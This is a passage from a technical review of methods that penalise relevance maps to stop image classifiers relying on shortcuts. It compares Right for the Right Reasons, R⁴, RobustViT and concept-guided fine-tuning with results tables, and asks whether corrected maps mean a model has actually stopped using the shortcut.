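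This becomes harder when the irrelevant region is large, because there are too many possible changes to search for the worst one. Heo and colleagues show that training that only averages over random changes can give too little weight to the relevant input. In a linear model with one relevant input and $D$ irrelevant inputs that each reveal the answer, the relevant input gets a weight of $K/(K+D)$, where a larger $K$ means that this input is less noisy. With $K = 10$ and $D = 90$, its weight is only 0.1. Combining the two kinds of penalty worked best in their experiments.

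### Penalising the largest gradient nearby

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, return to gradients but penalise the largest one in a neighbourhood of each training image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{R^4} = \ell\big(f(x),y\big) + \lambda \max_{\lVert\xi\rVert<\epsilon}\big\lVert m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\rVert_2 .$$

Here $\xi$ is a change to the masked region and $\epsilon$ limits its size. The method is called R⁴, for "robustly right for the right reasons". In the flat example, a neighbourhood of radius 2 around $s = 1$ runs from −1 to 3. It includes the slope, where the gradient is 10, so the penalty is $10\lambda$ instead of zero. A radius of 0.4 would reach down only to $s = 0.6$ and miss the slope.

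The largest gradient also limits how much the shortcut can change the score. If the gradient in the masked region never exceeds $\delta$ in the neighbourhood, changing that region by a distance $r$ changes the score by at most $\delta r$. A small gradient at the training point alone does not guarantee this limit.

Finding the exact maximum is not feasible in a deep network, so Ghitu and colleagues offer three approximations. Rand-R⁴ tries random changes and keeps the one that alters the gradient most. In the flat example with radius 2, the slope takes up a quarter of the neighbourhood, so ten random tries have a 94% chance of hitting it at least once. Adv-R⁴ searches step by step for a change that moves the gradient further from its original value. It is usually more efficient, but it has no direction to follow when it starts on flat ground, so in this example it would never leave $s = 1$.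 Cert-R⁴ uses the range of values each unit could take across the neighbourhood to compute an upper bound on the gradient's change. This bound always accounts for the slope, but it becomes very loose in large networks.

As written, the formulas for all three measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the training point, not how large it is. These are equal in the flat example, where the gradient at the training point is zero. But if the score were $10s$ everywhere, the gradient would be 10 everywhere, so the penalty would be zero for a model that relied completely on the shortcut. An implementation would also need to penalise the gradient at the training point.

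They compared the methods on six datasets. Decoy DERM has skin images with a coloured patch in the corner, and Decoy IMDB has film reviews with an added word that reveals the label. ISIC has photographs of skin lesions, and about half of the benign ones show coloured patches beside the lesion. Plant has images of leaves on a background that reveals the label. The figures are worst-group accuracy in percent, except for Salient ImageNet, where they are sensitivity to noise on core features relative to spurious ones (higher is better).

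| Dataset | No penalty | Right for the Right Reasons | Heo and colleagues, combined | Rand-R⁴ | Adv-R⁴ | Cert-R⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 22.4 | 85.4 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 94.7 |
| Decoy DERM | 48.4 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 69.5 | 70.5 | 78.1 |
| Decoy IMDB | 0.1 | 64.7 | – | 74.0 | 83.0 | – |
| ISIC | 51.7 | 63.0 | 70.9 | 78.2 | 66.7 | 71.5 |
| Plant | 52.5 | 64.8 | 76.0 | 66.5 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
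| Salient ImageNet | 48.5 | 51.6 | – | 62.4 | 68.5 | – |

On every dataset, at least one version of R⁴ came first, but the best version varied and some results were unstable. On Plant, for instance, Rand-R⁴'s accuracy had a standard deviation of 29 points between runs. Simply replacing the gradient in *Right for the Right Reasons* with SmoothGrad changed worst-group accuracy by less than 4 points on each of the five datasets where it was measured.

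On ISIC, *Right for the Right Reasons* lowered average accuracy from 82.0% to 72.5%. A measure of how much the gradient can vary fell from 0.42 to 0.002 in the masked region, but also from 0.45 to 0.002 in the rest of the image. The model apparently reduced the penalty by becoming insensitive to the whole image. ISNet's division by the object's relevance is meant to prevent this.

Weight decay may partly explain the older methods' results. When Ghitu and colleagues varied the share of Decoy MNIST images with masks, the accuracy of most methods hardly changed, but it fell quickly when they changed the weight decay. Cert-R⁴, by contrast, worked without weight decay and failed only when no images had masks. However, its accuracy dropped sharply when they changed the number of layers.

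Accurate masks mattered more than having many of them. Masks that were too large did the most damage, because they also penalised the object.

None of the models in these experiments was a vision transformer. The largest were ResNet-18, used for Salient ImageNet, and BERT, a text transformer used for the film reviews. The certified results come from networks with at most seven layers.

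## What happened when the relevance maps of vision transformers were optimised?

*Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* applies a map penalty to vision transformers that are already trained. The method, called RobustViT after its code, fine-tunes a model on 1,500 photographs so that its GAE maps resemble the outlines of the objects. Chefer and colleagues chose fine-tuning because training large transformers from scratch with such a penalty would have taken more computing power than they had. They could fine-tune the small and medium-sized models on a single gaming graphics card.

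### The three losses

Two of the losses act on the map:

$$\mathcal{L}_{bg} = \text{MSE}(R\odot\bar S,\ 0), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{fg} = \text{MSE}(R\odot S,\ 1).$$

$R$ is the relevance map, $S$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, $\bar S$ is the reverse, and MSE is the mean squared difference. The background loss pulls scores outside the object towards 0, and the foreground loss pulls scores on the object towards 1. A third loss raises the model's confidence:

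$$\mathcal{L}_{conf} = -\ln p_{\max},$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of whichever class the model currently predicts. The total is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.8\,\big(2\,\mathcal{L}_{bg} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{fg}\big) + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{conf}.$$

Suppose an image has two object patches with scores of 0.6 and 0.2, and two grass patches with scores of 0.5 and 0.1. The background loss is (0.25 + 0.01)/4 = 0.065. The foreground loss is (0.16 + 0.64 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.7. The two ones come from the grass patches and are constant, so they don't affect training. If the model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.7, the confidence loss is 0.36 and the total loss is about 0.34.

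With these weights, training penalises a background score that is 0.5 too high almost seven times as heavily as an object score that is 0.5 too low. Chefer and colleagues say they chose this imbalance because the relevance maps more often highlighted the background than covered too little of the object, and because pushing every object patch's score strongly towards 1 would stop the model from concentrating on distinctive parts.

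They also describe 1 as the highest possible relevance, but the GAE formula has no upper limit, and its scores grow with the logits. The losses as written don't rescale the map, so a model could bring its object scores closer to 1 partly by enlarging its logits, without relying more on the object.

The confidence loss is meant to keep the model's output close to that of the original, but its formula doesn't refer to the original model. If fine-tuning changes the prediction for a photograph of a lemon from "lemon" to "golf ball", the loss starts to reinforce "golf ball".

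### Fine-tuning on 1,500 photographs

Chefer and colleagues took three training images from each of 500 ImageNet classes and left out the other 500 to see whether the effect would carry over to them. Training ran for 50 epochs in batches of eight, or about 9,400 small updates. They used the same loss weights for every model and varied only the learning rate. They picked the highest rate that didn't lower accuracy on 414 validation images by more than 2 to 3 points or increase the confidence loss. They used the shifted test sets only for the final evaluation.

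The masks came either from ImageNet-S, which supplies outlines drawn by people, or from TokenCut, an automatic method that finds the main object using a vision transformer trained without labels. The seven models were ViT-B and the larger ViT-L, three sizes of AugReg (vision transformers trained with more image alterations and regularisation), and two sizes of DeiT.

### Accuracy before and after

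The second column of the table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, over the seven models with human masks. The other columns give ViT-B's accuracy in percent, including with two older methods that penalise input gradients on the background.

| Test set | Average change | ViT-B before | GradMask | Right for the Right Reasons | RobustViT, human masks | RobustViT, automatic masks |
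|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | −0.8 | 81.5 | 81.8 | 81.9 | 80.3 | 80.4 |
| ImageNet-v2 | −0.3 | 71.1 | 71.4 | 71.4 | 70.0 | 69.8 |
| ImageNet-A | +5.8 | 16.0 | 17.5 | 18.9 | 24.1 | 23.0 |
| ObjectNet | +5.0 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 38.1 | 42.2 | 40.8 |
| ImageNet-R | +2.7 | 33.8 | 34.5 | 34.8 | 36.3 | 35.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +0.9 | 35.4 | 35.8 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| SI-Score, location | +3.6 | 33.3 | 34.6 | 35.6 | 38.6 | 38.4 |
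| SI-Score, rotation | +5.2 | 39.1 | 40.7 | 41.9 | 46.2 | 44.8 |
| SI-Score, size | +4.3 | 55.6 | 57.0 | 58.0 | 61.0 | 60.2 |

RobustViT made the models clearly more accurate on most shifted images and slightly less accurate on ordinary ones. ViT-B's accuracy fell by 1.2 points on the ImageNet validation set and rose by 8.1 points on ImageNet-A. On a mixture of the two, the fine-tuned model would be more accurate overall than the original if more than about 13% of the photographs were like those in ImageNet-A.

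Automatic masks worked as well as human ones, so the method doesn't require anyone to draw outlines. Averaged over the seven models, the automatic masks raised accuracy by 6.1 points on ImageNet-A and 5.0 on ObjectNet, and lowered it by 0.5 on ImageNet.

The gains also persisted when Chefer and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with three random choices of 500 classes. ViT-B averaged 23.6% on ImageNet-A, with a standard deviation of 0.7. They report that the improvement exceeded the variation between runs on every shifted test set, but their table shows no gain for DeiT-B on sketches, where it scored 31.2% before and after fine-tuning.

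The gains were smallest on drawings and sketches. Chefer and colleagues attribute this to the images' plain or missing backgrounds. That explanation fits the idea that the fine-tuned models rely less on backgrounds. The larger gains on ObjectNet and SI-Score are more ambiguous, because the objects in those datasets also vary in pose or size.

The maps changed as intended. On a separate set of photographs with outlined objects, Chefer and colleagues divided the area shared by the map and the outline by the total area the two cover together. This overlap rose from 58.3% to 65.8% for ViT-B and from 43.6% to 61.0% for AugReg-L. But the models whose maps improved most did not always gain the most accuracy. Across the seven models, the correlation between the change in overlap and the change in accuracy is about 0.6 for ImageNet-A and 0.25 for ObjectNet, and seven models are too few to distinguish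 either correlation from zero.

An appendix adds perturbation tests, which alter the image and check whether the effect matches the map. Chefer and colleagues conclude from them that the new maps still faithfully reflect the model's reasoning. As noted earlier, though, a good average score on such tests doesn't show that the maps would reveal a shortcut.

### How fair is the comparison with older methods?

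GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons improved ViT-B on all nine test sets, including ImageNet, but their gains on shifted images were much smaller than RobustViT's. Chefer and colleagues report no results for either method on the two large models, because they had to tune both methods separately for each model and found it hard to get the background losses to converge. Better settings might have narrowed the gap with RobustViT.

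The older methods also train on the true labels, while RobustViT reinforces the model's own predictions. When Chefer and colleagues gave RobustViT the true labels instead, ViT-B reached 21.5% on ImageNet-A, and RobustViT's lead over Right for the Right Reasons fell from 5.2 points to 2.6.

The version with true labels scored 81.7% on ImageNet, slightly above the original model, and kept about two-thirds of the gain on ImageNet-A. It is the better choice for someone who has labels and cannot accept a loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

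### Classes outside the fine-tuning set

On shifted images, accuracy rose about as much for the 500 classes that had no photographs in the fine-tuning set as for the classes that did. Chefer and colleagues report that ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 8.1 points in both groups, from 14.8% to 22.9% for the trained classes and from 17.2% to 25.3% for the rest. On ObjectNet, it rose by 7.5 points for the trained classes and 6.4 points for the rest. The change in the model was therefore not specific to the objects in the 1,500 photographs.

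Accuracy on ordinary images changed less evenly. ViT-B's ImageNet accuracy stayed at 82.0% for the trained classes but fell from 81.0% to 78.6% for the untrained ones. Over three middle-sized models, the average change was 0 points for the trained classes and −1.9 points for the untrained ones. Chefer and colleagues attribute the overall drop to reduced overfitting on ImageNet, but this doesn't explain why accuracy fell only for the untrained classes. The models may also have started to predict the trained classes more often.

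Results varied much more between individual classes than these averages show. Classes with small objects often improved, while classes that benefit from context, or whose object is itself part of the background, tended to get worse. On ImageNet-A, pool tables and breastplates declined the most. To avoid picking favourable examples, Chefer and colleagues looked at the first photographs in each class that ViT-B had classified correctly before fine-tuning and wrongly afterwards.

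In each of the three pool-table photographs, the fine-tuned model labelled an object in front of the table. The label was correct in two of them, but in the third the model labelled a hat "bucket". On ImageNet-v2, it labelled some breastplates "cuirass" (armour that includes a breastplate) and some miniature poodles "toy poodle" or "Lhasa apso".

Some of these answers are as reasonable as the official labels. But the pool tables point to a real limitation, because a model that favours foreground objects will miss a labelled object that fills the background. ViT-L may have made the same mistake on an ImageNet photograph of a coral reef, which it classified correctly before fine-tuning and as a leatherback turtle afterwards.

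### Which loss produces the gain?

Chefer and colleagues also fine-tuned ViT-B and DeiT-B with some of the losses switched off. The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet-A for each combination. The top row without the confidence loss is the unmodified model.

| Map losses | ViT-B, no confidence loss | ViT-B, with confidence loss | DeiT-B, no confidence loss | DeiT-B, with confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
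| None | 16.0 | – | 12.9 | – |
| Foreground only | 8.9 | 19.1 | 6.9 | 13.2 |
| Background only | 18.0 | 24.1 | 13.1 | 17.9 |
| Both | 17.9 | 24.1 | 15.5 | 17.2 |

Adding the foreground loss to the other two made no difference to the accuracy of ViT-B here and slightly lowered that of DeiT-B. It helped ViT-B most on ImageNet-R, where fine-tuning raised accuracy from 33.8% to 36.3% with the foreground loss and to 34.3% without it.

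Removing the background loss reduces the gains more. Without it, ViT-B gains only 3.1 points on ImageNet-A instead of 8.1, and DeiT-B gains 0.3 instead of 4.3. On ObjectNet, however, ViT-B still gains 4.6 points instead of 7.1. The background loss also causes most of the drop in ImageNet accuracy, since ViT-B returns to its original 81.5% without it.

The confidence loss had different effects on the two models. Without it, ViT-B gained only 1.9 points on ImageNet-A and lost 3.7 on ImageNet. For DeiT-B, the two map losses alone raised accuracy on all nine test sets, including from 31.4% to 36.1% on ObjectNet and from 80.8% to 81.0% on ImageNet. Because that run had no loss on the predictions, it is the best evidence in the study that optimising the maps can itself make a model more accurate.

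Either map loss is harmful on its own. A model can minimise the background loss by shrinking the whole map to zero, and the foreground loss by spreading relevance over the whole image. With only the background loss, ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet fell to 66.0%. Using the two losses together rules out both solutions.

### The missing run

The ablations don't include a run with the confidence loss alone, which is the most important run for ViT-B. In each of the other three rows of the table, adding the confidence loss raises ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-A by between 6.1 and 10.2 points. If it did the same for the unmodified model, accuracy would reach at least 22% without any mask or map. The map losses would then account for only about 2 of the 8.1 points.

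But the confidence loss may help mainly by repairing damage that the map losses do to the classifier. An unmodified model has no such damage, so the confidence loss alone might leave it close to 16%, which would mean that most of the improvement came from optimising the maps. There is some reason to expect this, because the models had already trained on the photographs used for fine-tuning. They were probably confident about many of them, and at a probability of 0.99 the confidence loss is only 0.01. The published results fit both explanations.

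The ablation tables also omit ordinary fine-tuning on the true labels of the same 1,500 photographs. Right for the Right Reasons comes closest to this control, because it combines true labels with a gradient penalty. It raised ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-A to 18.9%, so up to 2.9 points of the gain might be achievable without GAE relevance maps.

### Does the map have to be faithful?

In another ablation, Chefer and colleagues replaced GAE with two maps made from attention weights alone. They had chosen GAE partly because earlier work had found such maps unfaithful. The table gives accuracy in percent.

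| Map in the loss | ViT-B, ImageNet-A | ViT-B, ObjectNet | DeiT-B, ImageNet-A | DeiT-B, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 16.0 | 35.1 | 12.9 | 31.4 |
| GAE | 24.1 | 42.2 | 17.2 | 35.9 |
| Last-layer attention | 21.7 | 40.0 | 15.4 | 34.0 |
| Attention rollout | 23.4 | 40.9 | 14.4 | 32.6 |

GAE was the best choice of map in every column, as we would expect if a map's faithfulness mattered. But on ViT-B, rollout gained 7.4 points on ImageNet-A, compared with 8.1 for GAE, and did better than last-layer attention, even though it scored worst of the three maps in Mehri and colleagues' deletion tests on this model. A map's score on a deletion test is therefore a poor guide to how much a model gains from training on it.

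One possible explanation is that rollout can be a good way to change a model even if it describes the model badly. Rollout counts every route through the attention layers, so if a grass patch scored zero, no content from that patch could reach the CLS token in that image, whatever the value vectors contained. A GAE score of zero guarantees much less, because GAE discards negative evidence. In practice, fine-tuning only reduces the scores and doesn't bring them to zero, so rollout's guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

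Rollout did worse on DeiT-B, where it kept only about a third of the gain on ImageNet-A (1.5 of 4.3 points), while last-layer attention kept more than half. With rollout, DeiT-B's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 80.8%, so the penalty may have changed this model less. Two models are too few to show which pattern is typical.

### Masks of parts instead of whole objects

RobustViT's masks treat every part of an object alike. Elisha and colleagues argue that this is too coarse, because a beak and wings identify a bird better than its whole silhouette does. Useful evidence can also lie outside the object, such as a branch for a lorikeet or water for a duck. Their method, Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning, keeps RobustViT's 1,500 images, 50 epochs and confidence loss, and builds on its code. It changes the masks, the relevance map and the formula for the map losses.

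To make the masks, Elisha and colleagues first had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, list visible features of each class. They then used GroundedSAM, a tool that outlines whatever a text prompt describes, to find these features in the images. They checked each feature on 30 images of its class and kept it if GroundedSAM found it in at least 15% of them. This left 1,852 features for 500 classes, or nearly four per class. The mask for an image covers every listed feature that GroundedSAM finds in it, though the tool often misses parts that take up less than 2% of the image.

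A feature can enter the mask because it is common in photographs of the class, but shortcuts are common in those photographs too. Water is the same kind of cue for a duck as grass is for a cow. A second filter required the features to overlap with the object, but it removed none of those that had passed the first. The method may therefore reward some of the context that RobustViT suppresses.

The new map loss uses logarithms:

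$$\mathcal{L}_{align} = -\frac{0.5}{|S|}\sum_{p\in S}\ln\Phi_p \;-\; \frac{1.2}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p\in\bar S}\ln(1-\Phi_p).$$

Here $\Phi_p$ is the relevance of patch $p$, between 0 and 1. The set $S$ contains the patches inside the mask, and $\bar S$ contains those outside it. The map loss has a weight of 0.8 and the confidence loss 0.2, as in RobustViT.

The logarithm heavily penalises low relevance inside the mask. For a patch with a relevance of 0.01, the penalty is 4.6 before weighting, compared with 0.98 under RobustViT's squared error. The formula also averages over the inside and the outside of the mask separately, so a small object counts as much as a large one. In RobustViT's loss, an object that covers 20 of the 196 patches accounts for only about a tenth of the terms.

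### Whole-object masks against concept masks

Elisha and colleagues report different scores for the same models in different tables. After Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning, ViT-B scores 48.5% on ImageNet-R in the main results but 36.7% in the comparison of masks. Before any fine-tuning, DINOv2 scores 17.5% on ImageNet-A in one table, but 24.1% and 21.4% on the two halves of the classes in another. These gaps are larger than most of the differences between methods, so each comparison here takes its before and after values from a single table.

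To isolate the effect of the masks, they kept their new loss and replaced the concept masks with human-drawn outlines of the whole object. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test set | ViT-B before | ViT-B, object masks | ViT-B, concept masks | DINOv2 before | DINOv2, object masks | DINOv2, concept masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 81.53 | 80.25 | 82.57 | 83.15 | 82.04 | 83.62 |
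| ImageNet-A | 16.09 | 24.12 | 26.05 | 17.52 | 25.91 | 27.88 |
| ObjectNet | 35.12 | 41.70 | 42.29 | 36.78 | 43.15 | 43.91 |
| ImageNet-R | 33.81 | 35.95 | 36.69 | 35.20 | 37.14 | 38.02 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.47 | 36.01 | 36.28 | 36.83 | 37.12 | 37.61 |

Whole-object masks account for most of the improvement on shifted photographs, including 8.0 points of ViT-B's 10.0-point gain on ImageNet-A and about nine-tenths of its gain on ObjectNet. The advantage of concept masks is clearest on ordinary images, where they raise ViT-B's accuracy by 1.0 point, while object masks lower it by 1.3.

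Elisha and colleagues credit the finer detail of the concept masks. Another possibility is that these masks let the model keep useful context, which would help most on ImageNet, where objects appear in their usual surroundings. Training on masks that contain only parts of the object would distinguish between the two explanations.

The effect of filtering the features is also puzzling. ViT-B reached 27.9% on ImageNet-A with the default filter and 26.0% when Elisha and colleagues used the unfiltered list. A much stricter filter gave 24.6%, which they attribute to the loss of informative features. A filter looser than the default gave 25.1%, less than no filter. They blame noise from poor features, but the unfiltered list should have had even more of that noise.

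### Four relevance methods

Elisha and colleagues then compared AttnLRP with three other maps in their training loss. One of these, iterated integrated attributions, is an earlier method from the same group. The table gives ViT-B's accuracy in percent after fine-tuning.

| Map in the loss | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 25.88 | 43.32 |
| Gradient rollout | 26.43 | 46.92 |
| Iterated integrated attributions | 26.94 | 47.58 |
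| AttnLRP | 27.82 | 48.54 |

AttnLRP came first on both test sets, but on ImageNet-A all four methods were within 2 points of each other. The table has no row for the unmodified model, so it doesn't show what share of the gain each method achieved. If the code follows the simplified formula printed in the paper, this comparison did not test the full AttnLRP method.

### How far the newer results confirm the older ones

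Some of the numbers reported for Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning are hard to explain. One table lists 24 accuracies for the unmodified ConvNeXt-V2, a convolutional network. When truncated to one decimal place, all 24 equal the values that Chefer and colleagues had published for AugReg-B, a vision transformer. In the loss ablation, four of the five ImageNet-A results for fine-tuned models also match RobustViT's when truncated this way, although the two methods use different masks, maps and formulas.

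Another oddity in the main results is that four very different networks all finish between 27.7% and 27.9% on ImageNet-A, although their accuracy on ImageNet ranges from 81.4% to 87.3%. Until these patterns are explained, the newer ablation cannot count as independent confirmation of the older one, and the other results call for caution too.

With that caveat, a second team, Elisha and colleagues, partially replicated RobustViT by running it as a baseline for their own method. They included two newer vision transformers, DINOv2 and DeiT-III. The table gives accuracy in percent on the rotation part of SI-Score. RRDA is a method that uses explanations to alter the training images.

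| Model | Before | Right for the Right Reasons | RRDA | RobustViT, human masks | Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 40.3 | 44.8 | 50.7 | 51.7 | 52.2 |
| DINOv2 | 41.1 | 45.7 | 50.4 | 49.6 | 51.9 |
| DeiT-III | 42.0 | 46.4 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 51.6 |

RobustViT improved all three models. Its gain on ViT-B was 11.4 points, compared with 7.1 in the original study, so the effect was in the same direction but larger. RRDA achieved more than 85% of the gain from Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning on every model. If these figures are right, most of the benefit on this test comes from altering the images, and penalising the maps as well adds little.

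DINOv2 and DeiT-III started only 1 to 2 points above ViT-B on this test, so the results are weak evidence about models that are already much more robust. The original experiments by Chefer and colleagues offer a better hint. Fine-tuning raised the ImageNet-A accuracy of AugReg-L, the most accurate of the seven models beforehand, from 34.7% to 42.1%. DeiT-S, the least accurate, rose only from 8.3% to 10.1%, so within that range a stronger starting model did not mean a smaller gain.

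## Does a corrected map mean that the model has stopped using the shortcut?

When training moves a relevance map from the grass to the cow, the model may have stopped using the grass. It may also still use the grass, so that only the map has changed. The two hypotheses predict different results in tests that don't depend on the map in the training loss:

| Test | The model relies less on the shortcut | Only the map has changed |
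|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the shortcut no longer goes with the label | Rises | Stays the same |
| Accuracy on images with only the shortcut | Falls towards guessing | Stays high |
| Maps from methods that training did not use | Move to the object too | Hardly change |

None of these tests is enough by itself. Accuracy under shift can rise because a penalty reduces overfitting in general, and accuracy on the shortcut alone can fall because the model has got worse overall.

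The second hypothesis could be true, because a model's maps can be altered without changing its predictions. The flat-score example in the section on training also showed that a gradient penalty can be zero for a model that depends entirely on the shortcut. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens in practice.

### X-rays with a planted correlation

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, began by assuming that good maps and good generalisation go together. They trained ResNet-18 networks on one synthetic task and two X-ray tasks, with ten runs per method. In each task, the shortcut mostly or always accompanied one class in the training images and the other in the test images. A network that relied only on the shortcut would therefore do worse than guessing, with an AUC below 0.5.

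In the synthetic task, the network had to tell images with one cross from images with two, and a small box in a bottom corner revealed the answer. Ordinary training led to an AUC of 0. Runs with better maps tended to have a higher AUC, as the first hypothesis predicts. The exception was networks trained only on images in which the area outside the crosses was scrambled. They generalised well, although their maps still marked the box.

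In the first X-ray task, networks had to detect an enlarged heart. In the training images, 90% of the sick patients came from one of two image collections, compared with only 10% in the test images. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the X-ray. In the second task, networks had to detect pneumonia, which was similarly linked to the direction from which the X-ray was taken. Here the masks were boxes that experts had drawn around the signs of pneumonia.

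Viviano and colleagues compared GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons with methods that use the masks without computing a map. One of these, ActDiff, has the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clf}} + \lambda\,\lVert o(x_{\text{masked}}) - o(x)\rVert_2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clf}}$ is the task loss, $o$ stands for the network's internal features just before the classification, and $x_{\text{masked}}$ is the image with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. The penalty is small if shuffling those pixels hardly changes the features. The adversarial method has a similar aim, but uses a second network that tries to tell from the features whether the image was masked.

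The table gives the AUC on test images and the overlap between the mask and the brightest part of the integrated-gradients map.

| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
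| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02. GradMask had the best maps, most clearly when Viviano and colleagues used plain gradients to measure the overlap (0.17, against 0.10 for ordinary training). But its AUC was no better than guessing. Across all the X-ray runs, they found no positive relationship between overlap and AUC, and they now doubt that maps can show whether a model has overfitted.

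This is stronger evidence against using maps for diagnosis than against penalising them. The clearest mismatch comes from ActDiff, which doesn't train the map. GradMask, which does, improved both the maps and the AUC in both X-ray tasks. On pneumonia, its AUC rose from 0.20 to 0.49, which is a large gain because the network no longer systematically ranked patients the wrong way round. Right for the Right Reasons improved neither, but the search for its penalty weight had settled on 0.0001, the lowest value allowed, so the penalty was practically switched off.

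The overlaps on pneumonia are also too low to conclude much from. They compare the mask with the brightest part of each map, which had as many pixels as the mask. If both regions cover a tenth of the image and are unrelated, their expected overlap is about 0.05, the same as the overlap measured after ordinary training. The fall to 0.02 may therefore be a change from one uninformative map to another.

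Viviano and colleagues also acknowledge that they used small medical datasets with severe shifts and that their masks cannot exclude a confounder inside them. They add that a network can learn a filter from tissue inside the mask that responds to similar tissue outside it. This could explain why maps still marked areas outside the mask after training.

The gains on pneumonia also depended on using validation images with the shortcut reversed to choose the penalty weight and when to stop training. In a second experiment, the validation images had the same correlation as the training images, and the weight was fixed at 1. ActDiff's AUC on pneumonia was then 0.33, while GradMask and ordinary training both scored 0.37. In the heart task, however, GradMask kept its advantage, at 0.74 against 0.64.

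### Patches, backgrounds and tints

Dembinsky and colleagues tested the two hypotheses more directly by showing trained models the shortcut alone. Their images showed clothing on photographic backgrounds, and the planted shortcut (a patch, background or tint) matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. With ten classes, a shortcut that carried no information would match in 10%. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and fine-tuned a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet.

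They compared four additions to the task loss, all based on the method of Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*:

| Objective | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Errors on a copy of the image with the background replaced by a plain colour |
| Uncertainty | Confident answers when a disc covers the object |
| Invariance | The share of the map that lies outside the object |
| Alignment | Differences between the map and the object's outline |

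The first two train the model on altered images. The other two train the map, for which Dembinsky and colleagues used plain input gradients.

Sufficiency raised accuracy on images with a scrambled shortcut by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. Invariance and Alignment, the map penalties mentioned in the first section, improved the maps most but raised this accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Improvement in the maps was therefore a poor predictor of improvement in behaviour.

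Foreground preference, the $\Phi$ defined in the first section, measured reliance as accuracy on the object alone minus accuracy on the shortcut alone. Without an extra objective, the ResNet-18 relied mainly on the patch at all three strengths. With the background and the tint, it relied mostly on the object at 50% and more on the shortcut at 95%. Sufficiency produced the clearest shift towards the object, for patches and strong background shortcuts. Invariance and Alignment had smaller and less consistent effects.

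Foreground preference can also rise while the model gets worse at recognising clothes. Suppose a model scores 60% on the object alone and 90% on the shortcut alone, so $\Phi$ is −30 points. If training lowers these scores to 50% and 60%, $\Phi$ rises to −10 points. Uncertainty had this kind of effect in some settings, so Dembinsky and colleagues report both accuracies alongside the difference.

The map penalty may have changed the map more than the behaviour partly because Dembinsky and colleagues scaled each map to a fixed total before applying the penalty. If the gradient has size 2 on the patch and 2 on the object, half of the map lies on the patch. The model can halve that share by raising the object's gradient to 6. It would then rely more on the object, but the patch would still affect the output as much as before.

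Sufficiency training masks the patch in some of the training images, so the model has to learn to recognise the object without it. This reduces the patch's influence but doesn't stop the model from using the patch when it is present. If the object adds 3 to the correct class's logit and a misleading patch adds 4 to another's, the model is right when the background is plain but wrong when the patch is there.

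The gains from the map penalties may also be small because the penalties were too weak. Dembinsky and colleagues tried penalty weights up to 1, but the Invariance loss was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the task loss, especially for the vision transformer. They argue that the range was wide enough because small weights already changed the maps and larger ones added little. That shows the maps had stopped changing, but a stronger penalty might still have changed the model's behaviour. However, they chose the weights by accuracy on images with a scrambled shortcut, and making such images requires knowing the shortcut, so all the reported gains are somewhat optimistic.

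### When the map moves further than the model

Dembinsky and colleagues also measured whether the new maps were faithful. Their test removes 5% of the pixels at a time, once starting with the highest-scoring pixels and once starting with the lowest-scoring, and checks after each step whether the model still predicts the original class. If the map is faithful, the prediction should change early in the first run and late in the second. At each step, the faithfulness score rises if the model keeps its original prediction only in the second run, and falls if it does so only in the first. Early steps count most; with 20 steps, the tenth counts about a sixth as much as the first.

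The most informative case is the ResNet-18 trained with the 95% patch and all four objectives combined. Its accuracy on scrambled shortcuts rose, it did better on the object alone and worse on the patch alone, and its maps moved to the object. The correction had worked by all these measures, but the faithfulness scores fell. Dembinsky and colleagues infer that the maps had moved further towards the object than the model's behaviour had.

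So both hypotheses can be partly true of the same model. It may rely less on the patch than before, but more than its new map suggests. A person who saw only the new map would overestimate the correction.

A fall in faithfulness doesn't show that a correction was only cosmetic, though. With the 95% background shortcut, Sufficiency improved accuracy and foreground preference, but faithfulness scores fell for all six map methods in the study.

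Dembinsky and colleagues report that their overall conclusions about reliance, plausibility and faithfulness also hold for the vision transformer. Its faithfulness scores rose more often than the ResNet-18's, in part because they started lower in several settings. The two models were also pretrained differently, so architecture may not be the reason for this difference.

### Shortcuts without a location

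None of the objectives worked reliably against the tint. A penalty on attribution outside the object relies on the shortcut lying outside the object, but a tint covers the object as well as the background.

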